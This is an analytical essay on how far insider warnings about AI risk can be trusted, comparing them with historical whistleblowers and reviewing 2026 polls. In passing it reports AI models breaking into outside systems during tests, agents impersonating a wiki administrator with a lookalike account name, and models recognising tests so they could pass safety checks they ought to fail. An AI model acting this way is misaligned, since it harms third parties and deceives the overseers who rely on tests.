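Some false alarms become famous, but people tend not to call the person who raised them a whistleblower. In 1998 the medical researcher Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Most people now remember this as a health scare. If people reserve the word "whistleblower" for those who were right, a list of whistleblowers will have a good record however often warnings are wrong.

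One attempt to count false alarms seems to show that they are rare. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of overreacting to a danger. They judged only four to be false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the others were real risks, and the science was unsettled for another third.

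Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of this count because it labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. A bigger problem for judging insiders is that Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated in response, which excluded the vaccine scare. Most mistaken warnings from insiders would also be excluded, because nobody acts on them.

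### What people think they knew

Even when people remember a warning, knowing the outcome changes how convincing it seems. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments on this effect, known as hindsight bias.

Fischhoff gave students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence, which presented a different possible outcome to each group as the real one, so three groups received false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

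| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate by students who believed this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 comparisons across the study's events, students who thought an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than other students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their belief about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the account said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1.

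In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. The bias shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed what other students, who did not know the result, had answered. Their guesses of how likely the others had thought the supposed result were 8.7 points too high.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce these findings. A 2021 study of 890 people succeeded, but lesser-known attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Hindsight bias is probably real, since other researchers have found it with many other tasks, but Fischhoff's experiments may not be a reliable guide to how large it is elsewhere.

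Hindsight bias can also affect how insiders remember their own warnings. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events on the trips. Afterwards, if people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

Roger Boisjoly may also have remembered being more certain than he was. During the teleconference he could not quantify his concern, but in his memoir he recalled thinking that a successful flight was almost impossible. His July 1985 memo, which used the phrase "a jump ball", is better evidence of what he believed before the accident.

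Hindsight also makes it harder to judge the managers fairly. To anyone who knows how the flight ended, the soot in Boisjoly's photographs seems decisive and the leak on the 75-degree day seems like a distraction. Lawrence Mulloy had to weigh the two on the night of the decision, without that knowledge.

### Silenced insiders and cheap checks

People who trust insiders can reply that some correct warnings are missing from the record too. In the invented example, nobody speaks up at 10 of the 20 dangerous projects, and some of those may have had an employee who saw the danger and kept quiet.

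Employees have good reasons to keep quiet. In the sample of frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82 per cent of the named employees who exposed a fraud alleged that they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Many said they would not do it again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission substantiated complaints that operations staff at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida worked in a "chilled" environment, its term for a workplace where people feel discouraged from raising safety concerns.

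Suppose that one insider at each of the ten dangerous projects where nobody spoke out had feared the danger but kept quiet, and that ten insiders at safe projects had kept quiet about mistaken fears. If we include them, insiders' fears would be right 20 times in 120, or 17 per cent, which is still far below 90 per cent. The 10 per cent figure still applies when someone is judging a public resignation, because that insider did speak out. Silenced insiders matter more to anyone who takes a lack of resignations as a sign that a company is safe.

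Officials can also be justified in acting on warnings when few of them are right. Suppose that inspecting a project costs $1 million and always reveals any danger, and that an accident costs $500 million. If ten of 100 warnings were right, inspecting after all 100 would cost $100 million and prevent $5 billion in losses. The inspections would pay for themselves as long as more than one warning in 500 was right.

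But if the only possible response were to close each project, at $100 million apiece, heeding all 100 warnings would cost $10 billion to prevent the same $5 billion of damage. The response can also do harm. Hansen and Tickner note that the American measures against swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks.

The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring were asking for something close to an inspection. Someone could have checked what the company was monitoring before the tests went ahead, and the check would have been worthwhile even if such complaints were usually mistaken. Coxon's forecast is much harder to check, and the response he wants would cost far more. His supporters can say that even a small chance justifies a large expense when everyone's life is at stake. But that argument also supports acting on any other prediction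 of extinction, including a baseless one, so officials still have to ask how likely the prediction is to be right.

### A fair reference class for AI insiders

A reference class is the group of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. A fair one for AI insiders would need to select cases without regard to how they turned out. It might include every public safety warning by a current or former technical employee of a leading AI company since a fixed date, whether or not anyone paid attention. It should also include public claims by employees that the dangers were exaggerated, because those predictions can fail too.

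AIWI identified more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and has published 22 of them. It chose these because they concerned AI safety or the leading AI companies, which is a better rule than choosing the cases that succeeded. But it states that "100%" of its six named cases had an impact on the company, and it counts greater public scrutiny as an impact. A mistaken warning can attract scrutiny as easily as a correct one. AIWI also asked the whistleblowers to review their own case studies but did not ask the companies for their side.

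The class would have to separate concealed facts from disputed judgements, because an average of the two would describe neither. The e-mails about monitoring and the complaint about OpenAI's exit contracts belong with other specific claims that an outsider can check. The nuclear regulator's 22 per cent is a rough starting point for such claims, and both of the OpenAI claims have already been borne out. Coxon's warning belongs with other insiders' predictions of widespread harm from a new technology, such as Gregory Minor's letter about reactors and Pusztai's broadcast about food. There are too few well-documented cases of that kind to calculate a useful rate.

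Each warning would also need a date by which someone could judge it. Even with a date, a probability such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade is difficult to judge. If humanity is still here in 2036, the estimate may still have been reasonable, since a 10 per cent chance of extinction makes survival the likely outcome.

A record of past extinction warnings is also biased, because nobody would survive to add a correct one. People alive today would find only failed predictions whether the risk had been high or low. A fair list would have to rely on the smaller disasters that insiders predict will happen first, such as models breaking out of their tests, because people would survive to record whether they happened.

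## What AI insiders have revealed and what they have judged

The best-known warnings from AI insiders contain few facts that a company had hidden. Most of these insiders said the technology was becoming dangerous and their employers were moving too fast, and anyone could read much of this in the companies' own publications. They also made a few claims that an outsider with the right records could check, but these are easy to overlook among the forecasts.

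### The departures of 2024

When Jan Leike explained his exit from OpenAI in a series of posts in May 2024, he judged that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also made a factual claim, without giving figures, that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, so its allocation records would show whether it kept that promise.

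Daniel Kokotajlo had announced his own departure in April. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he had worked mainly on forecasting and had come to believe that OpenAI was neglecting safety in order to develop its models faster. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, but admitted he was "not sure what I'd want to say yet".

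His refusal to sign the agreement revealed more than his opinions did, because the agreement barred people who signed it from mentioning that it existed, and its terms became public only after someone had declined to sign. Sam Altman said he had not known that the agreement threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares. Vox then reported evidence that he and other senior leaders had approved those terms. In the tobacco cases, company documents also contradicted leaders' denials, but this secret concerned the treatment of staff, not the danger of a model.

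Thirteen people signed the "right to warn" letter that June, six of them anonymously. The risks they listed, from entrenched inequality to human extinction, were ones that the companies had already acknowledged. They also claimed that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, and have little obligation to share it. If so, the companies were keeping important facts from the public, but the signatories did not name any in the letter. Axios reported that they wanted companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and had an anonymous hotline, but it did not address whether it was withholding anything important.

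### Mrinank Sharma's letter and the July statement

Sharma's resignation letter of February 2026 is the hardest of these warnings to test. He wrote of his concern about AI, biological weapons and the state of the wider world, and said he would move back to Britain, study poetry and "become invisible". PC Gamer mocked the letter's four footnotes and closing poem, and noted its warmth towards Anthropic. Sharma wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he did not describe an occasion when they had given in to it. He named no product, date or decision, so nobody could confirm or refute the complaint. The letter is not much more useful as a forecast, because he described several crises at once and did not say how much AI contributed to the danger.

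*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July, was much more specific about what its signatories wanted. Reported signature counts differ because the list kept growing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave 1,134 on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. Akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. About 24 per cent of first-day signatories therefore withheld their names, compared with 46 per cent of the 2024 letter's signatories.

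The signatories had less to fear because their employers were on the same side, so signing the statement was not an act of defection. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

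The open letter from frontier lab employees did not expose anything either. Its signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Outsiders could already see that governments had no agreed way to slow the whole industry. The signatories' judgement was that governments might soon need one.

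The statement is still useful, if limited, evidence of what insiders think. Estimating what share of the workforce agrees with it would require knowing how many employees read the text and declined to sign, as well as the 1,324 who signed. The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Their signatures therefore don't show that they all support Jacob Coxon, who thinks a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary.

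### What Jacob Coxon claimed

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in a thread that Common Dreams reprinted in full. Most of the thread is forecast or moral judgement, which an outsider who knew everything Coxon knew could still dispute. He expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" to arrive soon, and he called accepting the race to build them "a hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from inside a private company.

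The facts behind Coxon's charge that the companies were "racing" were largely undisputed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins. But OpenAI also told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, eleven days before Coxon's posts. All of this was public, and readers could see restraint or a race depending on whether they gave more weight to the steps to pause or to the new training run.

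Unlike his other claims, two of Coxon's concerned what other insiders believed and said. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers who sound measured in public express fear in private. The second claim describes a concealed fact. Addison Yeaman's tobacco memo also exposed a gap between private and public views, but it was a written record, whereas Coxon named no executive and produced no message.

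Two researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's first claim. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10 per cent, but for the ten years to 2036, whereas Coxon had written of the end of the decade. Hubinger also said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he feared could emerge once AI systems began to improve themselves.

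The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly cautions that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put it far lower. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend) for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to solve it. He leads that work, so he is in a good position to know whether a plan exists. This admission deserved more attention than his percentage. It concerned a fact about the company, though that fact was public once he had posted it under his own name.

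Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In the Challenger case, NASA's managers were far less worried than its engineers. If Marks is right, Anthropic has the opposite pattern, which an anonymous staff survey could test.

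### What Coxon did not allege

Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, and he told the Wall Street Journal that he found its safety efforts earnest. The Next Web likewise reports that he called the work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but never fake. He believed that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

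His testimony in Anthropic's favour is limited in the same way as his criticism. He had worked there for only four months, in pretraining, so he could have missed a compromise made earlier or by another team. The Next Web notes that in February, before he arrived, Anthropic abandoned a safety policy commitment that it had made regardless of what its competitors did. Someone could reasonably call that a compromise, but Anthropic did it openly, so this is another disagreement about how to judge a known fact.

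Coxon did make one factual claim about the models, which he described as an everyday observation. "They know when they're being tested," he told Mills, and he said they would think about that during the test. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass a safety check that it ought to fail. But the claim was not a revelation either, since Anthropic had published evidence of such behaviour in its own models in 2025.

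The shares Coxon gave up are some evidence against the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to advertise powerful products. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their first shares vest, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but it is hard to see how his posts would have made them more valuable, since he accused OpenAI of understanding the danger less well than Anthropic did.

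### The report about a publicity firm

On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety advocates as clients, had booked Coxon's interviews. Coxon had previously insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, reposts the publication's summary, which cites unnamed sources. One of them said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

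The detail about Soares is more damaging. If the firm arranged interviews around his announcement before he made it, somebody there knew what he was planning, which would be difficult to reconcile with his denial. He might well have accepted help only afterwards, when his posts had made him famous overnight and many journalists were contacting him. The firm's e-mails and booking records could show when it arranged the interviews.

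The three General Electric engineers also had help with their publicity, and it did not make their technical claims less accurate, just as a publicity firm cannot make Coxon's forecast less likely to come true. But Coxon's honesty matters more than Bridenbaugh's did, because the regulator's letters supported Bridenbaugh's account of the missing forces, while the claim that executives express fear in private rests largely on Coxon's word. If he misled people about who was helping him, they have some reason to trust him less about conversations they cannot check.

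### Companies that disclose their own failures

The leading AI companies have left their critics much less to reveal than the cigarette makers did. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers routinely discuss odds of catastrophe of 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher. OpenAI itself raised serious unresolved questions about safety when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

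This candour also makes denial harder. Philip Morris could treat addiction as an open scientific question for years, but Amodei has signed a statement about the danger of AI systems designing their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. If this led to an accident, Anthropic could not plausibly say that nobody had foreseen it.

However, a company can be frank about the danger of AI in general and still keep quiet about a particular incident. Even OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack was less voluntary than it sounds, because the victim and the authorities already knew about it. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, noted growing calls for OpenAI to release more details.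 The public learned from a leak, months after the e-mails were sent, that two employees had warned executives about monitoring.

The clearest candidate for a concealed fact about a model's behaviour is an incident that drew far less attention than Coxon. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. On 26 May they began making some edits from an account they had created, whose name looked identical to that of one of the wiki's administrators but had a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e". The incident became public only in early September, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it many months earlier.

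If Moody is right, OpenAI kept quiet about an incident that involved a real website and the impersonation of a real person. The wiki's administrators could not have learned from the company's general warnings about AI who was editing their pages. The word "seems" matters, though, because the date of the edits shows only when the agents acted. It would take an internal record to show when someone at OpenAI noticed.

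The same problem arises with unreleased models. On 24 November Axios reported on AI company employees' fears about them. Whether such a model is too dangerous to release is a disputed judgement, but its behaviour in internal tests is a fact that outsiders cannot observe. Employees who warn about an existing model therefore have a much bigger advantage in knowledge over outsiders than Coxon had when he predicted the effects of future models.

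### Records that would settle a claim

The most useful internal record would show whether a company had broken one of its own rules. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk, at which it has promised to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face attack may have crossed that threshold, and at the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. If an internal assessment concluded that the model had reached the critical level and development went on anyway, those who accuse OpenAI of recklessness could cite a specific broken promise, when it was broken and who knew.

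Records would also help outsiders interpret the companies' reassurances. OpenAI said afterwards that the attack had not involved any models "planned for upcoming release", and that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. But the attack involved two models, that prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. This did not contradict OpenAI's statement, because a model already on sale is not an upcoming release. The attack logs would show how much each model contributed, which customers of GPT-5.6 Sol would want to know.

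For most of the other claims, one can name a document that would help check them and say what would remain a matter of judgement.

| Claim | Record that would test it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's safety team ran short of computing power | Allocation logs, compared with the promise of 2023 | Whether more computing power would have made the models safer |
| Executives hide how afraid they are | Dated private messages, compared with public statements from the same weeks | Whether their fears are justified |
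| Competition will make Anthropic cut corners | Requests to shorten or skip a safety test, and the approvals | Whether the missing test would have found anything |
| OpenAI knew about the wiki for months | The first internal report of the agents' edits | Whether it kept quiet deliberately |
| An unreleased model is too dangerous | Test logs, and successive drafts of the safety assessment | How the model would behave in public use |

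Successive drafts can be particularly revealing because comparing them shows what someone removed, as with the three versions of the Vancouver minutes. If a company's testers wrote that they could not contain a model and the published assessment left this out, the two texts together would be strong evidence of concealment. The omission could have an innocent explanation, such as a later test that went better, but the logs should show that.

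No document could prove that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. A leaked message in which a chief executive put it at 25 per cent would show what that person believed, just as Yeaman's memo showed what he believed about nicotine. Scientists could test by experiment whether nicotine was addictive, but nobody can test the chance of human extinction that way.

The closest available test of an insider's forecast is how well the same person has predicted smaller things. Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included forecasting, so the company may well have dated predictions about when models would reach a certain ability or whether an agent would escape from a test. If about eight in ten of the events that an insider gave an 80 per cent chance had happened, that insider's next forecast would deserve more weight than a stranger's. This evidence would be strongest for predictions about next year's models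 and much weaker for a prediction of extinction, which has no earlier cases to score.

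## Whether the warnings changed public opinion

The number of people who read a warning doesn't measure how many believed it. To show that a warning persuaded anyone, a pollster has to ask similar people the same question before and after it. Even then, any change in the answers may be due to something else that happened in between. Of the older cases, the General Electric resignations come closest to this standard, because pollsters were already asking Californians about nuclear power when the engineers left.

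### How Californians decided in 1976

*Nuclear Safety* (1976), a file of White House papers at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, includes two early poll results from the Field Research Corporation, a Californian firm. The share of voters who had heard of Proposition 15 rose from 45 per cent in December 1975, two months before the resignations, to 54 per cent in early March, after the resignations and the hearing in Congress.

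In March, Field divided the voters who knew of the measure into two groups. One group saw only the ballot wording, and the other also saw the arguments for and against. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *California Trip* contains a newspaper report of Field's last poll, taken in the week before the vote.

| Poll | People counted | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1975 | Voters who had heard of the measure | 42% | 40% | 18% |
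| March 1976, ballot wording only | Voters who had heard of the measure | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| March 1976, with arguments | Voters who had heard of the measure | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Week before the vote | 1,008 registered voters | 27% | 54% | 19% |

Support among voters who knew of the measure rose by about six points between December and March. The engineers may have contributed to that rise, but other factors could explain all of it. The campaign was under way, the March group included people who had only just heard of the measure, and Field may have worded its December question differently.

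Any gain in support from the warnings was fragile. If Field assigned the March groups at random, it ran a small experiment in which the arguments lowered support for the measure by eight points. Hans Mark, who ran a NASA research centre in California and opposed the measure, told the White House that a wide debate would defeat it. He also wanted a major newspaper to investigate the Creative Initiative Foundation, to which the three engineers belonged, so he evidently thought voters would care who was warning them.

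Voters did turn against the measure, but it is hard to attribute the drop in support to the engineers. Opponents had seven times as much money as supporters, and according to Pacific Gas and Electric they campaigned on higher costs and lost jobs. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* reports that a federal energy agency also sent nearly 80,000 pro-nuclear pamphlets to the state in April. *Who Changes Their Minds?*, a study of California ballot propositions, found only a weak relationship between a measure's first poll and its result, so an early lead there is weak evidence that a measure will pass.

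Proposition 15 would almost certainly have lost even without the legislature's three milder laws, although they may have reassured some of the 19 per cent who were undecided in the last poll. Field's interviewers had finished that poll by about 2 June, the day the legislature passed the laws, and the measure was already losing by two to one.

*Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979), a study for the research organisation RAND, surveyed more than 1,000 adults in two rounds to learn how voters reached their decisions. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, and those who knew more were hardly more likely to take one side than the other. The belief most closely tied to their opinion of nuclear power was how likely radioactive waste was to harm future generations.

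The engineers' most detailed testimony concerned containments, pipes and spray nozzles. They had the expertise to win arguments about such equipment, but few voters were deciding on that basis. The correlation between worry about waste and opposition to nuclear power does not prove that the worry caused the opposition, since people who already disliked nuclear power may have been readier to believe the worst about its waste. But it gives little reason to think that more technical evidence would have changed the result. RAND's *Evaluating nuclear power*, the final report of the same project, found that two-thirds of the public still supported nuclear development through 1978.

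### What an accident changed

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 is a useful comparison because it was an event rather than a forecast, yet it changed public opinion less than people tend to assume. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, reports that opposition had been growing for months before the accident. In October 1978 the pollster Harris found that 56 per cent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35 per cent were in favour. When CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had barely changed. Most people still believed that engineers could solve the safety problems, and the review concluded that support for nuclear power had not eroded.

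Some polls recorded a sharp drop in support for building more reactors just after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and support declined further in the 1980s. But the accident, which melted half the reactor core, did not immediately turn most Americans against nuclear power, so there is little reason to expect that the resignations of three General Electric engineers in 1976 had done so.

People also gave a different impression when asked directly about the accident's effect. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a Cambridge Reports poll in which 42 per cent said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and an equal share said it had not affected their opinion. A longtime opponent of reactors could truthfully give the first answer without having changed sides. Any poll that asked people whether an AI researcher's resignation had made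 them more worried would have the same problem.

### Challenger and the cigarette companies

Surveys of trust in NASA before and after January 1986 cannot separate the effect of the Thiokol engineers' disclosures from the effect of seven people dying on live television. The disclosures could have changed only what people believed about the cause of the accident. A better survey would have asked whether the accident was bad luck or NASA's fault, first in the few weeks between the explosion and the first reports of the teleconference, and again afterwards.

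The tobacco insiders were also unlikely to change many minds about whether smoking was dangerous. Since 1985, American cigarette packets had carried a warning that smoking causes lung cancer, and the Surgeon General had declared nicotine addictive in 1988. DeNoble and Wigand could change the public's view of the companies' honesty, but between 1994 and 1998 Americans also watched seven executives deny that nicotine was addictive, read the companies' own memos in the press and saw one state after another sue. Lower trust in cigarette companies by 1998 could have come from any of this.

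In both cases, the best evidence that insiders persuaded anyone concerns a few officials, the members of the presidential commission and David Kessler at the FDA. Nobody can separate the insiders' effect on public opinion as a whole from the effect of everything else in the news.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

There is much better data on attention for the AI warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's May 2024 post criticising OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, and Jacob Coxon's passed 100 million within days. These figures count how often a post appeared on a screen, so one person can account for several views, and scrolling past a post counts the same as reading it.

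Coxon was less senior than Leike and said much the same thing. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements over safety, starting with AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023. So the argument itself does not explain why Coxon's version spread so much further.

One explanation is that Americans had already turned against the industry for other reasons. Opinion on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, had been split three ways until February and March 2026, when a majority opposed them. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict construction. Hinton and Leike gave their warnings before this resentment existed, and Sharma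 resigned just as it was forming.

However, someone who objects to a data centre because of the electricity bill may not fear extinction. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees, appeared amid the same hostility but drew a far weaker political response than Coxon did. Its mild wording may be one reason, since asking for tools to control the pace of development is less alarming than accusing someone of gambling with people's lives.

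The models' break-ins during tests are another plausible cause, because they made a worse loss of control easier to imagine. They help explain why Coxon reached more people than Leike, but not why he reached more than the July signatories, who published their statement after OpenAI's models had escaped.

His colleagues' support does set him apart. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed him publicly, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called his account "broadly accurate". Journalists could report that current employees agreed with their former colleague. But it is hard to tell how much attention these endorsements drew, since his colleagues may have spoken up partly because so many people were already reading his posts.

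Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and by repeating it they make it seem more plausible to others, whether or not it is true. In a related process, the information cascade, even careful people can end up copying each other.

Suppose that each person has a private hunch about whether a technology is dangerous, that each hunch is right two times in three, and that the odds of danger start out even. The first two people to speak both say it is dangerous. The third privately thinks it is safe. Each of the first two opinions doubles the odds of danger and the third person's own hunch halves them, which gives

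2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or odds of 2 to 1 in favour of danger.

The third person therefore does best to agree with the first two, and the same is true for everyone after that. A million people can end up agreeing because of two hunches, and if the technology is safe, there is a 1 in 9 chance that both hunches were wrong.

This model does not fit Hubinger, Marks and Benton well, because they had their own knowledge of the problem before Coxon posted. It fits the people who reposted him much better. Under this model, the size of Coxon's audience is almost no evidence of whether he was right, and chance timing early on could have decided which resignation became famous.

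All of these explanations could be partly true. There are only a handful of warnings to compare, and they differed in wording, timing and author, so no one can work out how much each factor contributed.

Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Coxon may have persuaded some officials, or his audience may have made it safer for them to say what they already thought.

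### The polls of September 2026

Three pollsters published results on AI before the end of September. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, starting five days after Coxon resigned. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, another 20 per cent called the risk significant, and 26 per cent called it moderate.

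CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. On 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

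These figures are high, but they do not show that anyone had become more worried. In June, before Coxon's resignation, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The higher figures in September do not mean that fear had more than doubled, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something that could happen while thinking it unlikely.

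Survey answers about a pause depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one of the surveys, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 adults a year before Coxon resigned.

| Pollster | Date | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe | Just under two-thirds |
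| Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | A pause, because AI is already "good enough", over continued development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | A stop to powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, from four options | 30% |

Coxon's warning is very unlikely to have halved support for a pause, although the table could be read that way. Quinnipiac also offered a milder option, slowing development down, which 47 per cent of people chose. Many of them might have backed a pause if it had been the only cautious option.

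Quinnipiac did repeat one question word for word. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans said in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53 per cent. Bloomberg gives the March sample as 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3.

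This is the best available evidence on whether September's warnings changed minds, and it suggests they did not make people expect much more harm from AI in their own lives. It does not show whether more people came to fear extinction, the danger Coxon warned about. Someone could find a chatbot useful every day and still decide that he was right about superintelligence.

Most of the measured change came before Coxon's warnings. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54 per cent in April 2025 to 64 per cent in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after two years of improvement. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 per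 cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Coxon's audience was already becoming hostile to AI, so comparing polls from 2024 and September 2026 would credit him with a change that began before his warnings.

By October, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. There are no matching figures from before the resignation.

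People can also believe in a danger without caring enough to act on it. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, carried out between 29 May and 3 June, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. If Coxon had an effect, it may have been on how much people cared. Repeating the question about voters' top two issues would test this.

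### Separating the messenger from the message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 people each saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last.

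Eleven months later, a warning about extinction received more than 100 million views. The two results are compatible, because people may read a frightening post that would never get them to write to a senator. But the test only ranked messages against each other, so it could not show whether any of them changed a belief. Trippenbach and colleagues also varied the message but not the messenger, and Coxon's posts were unusual because of who wrote them.

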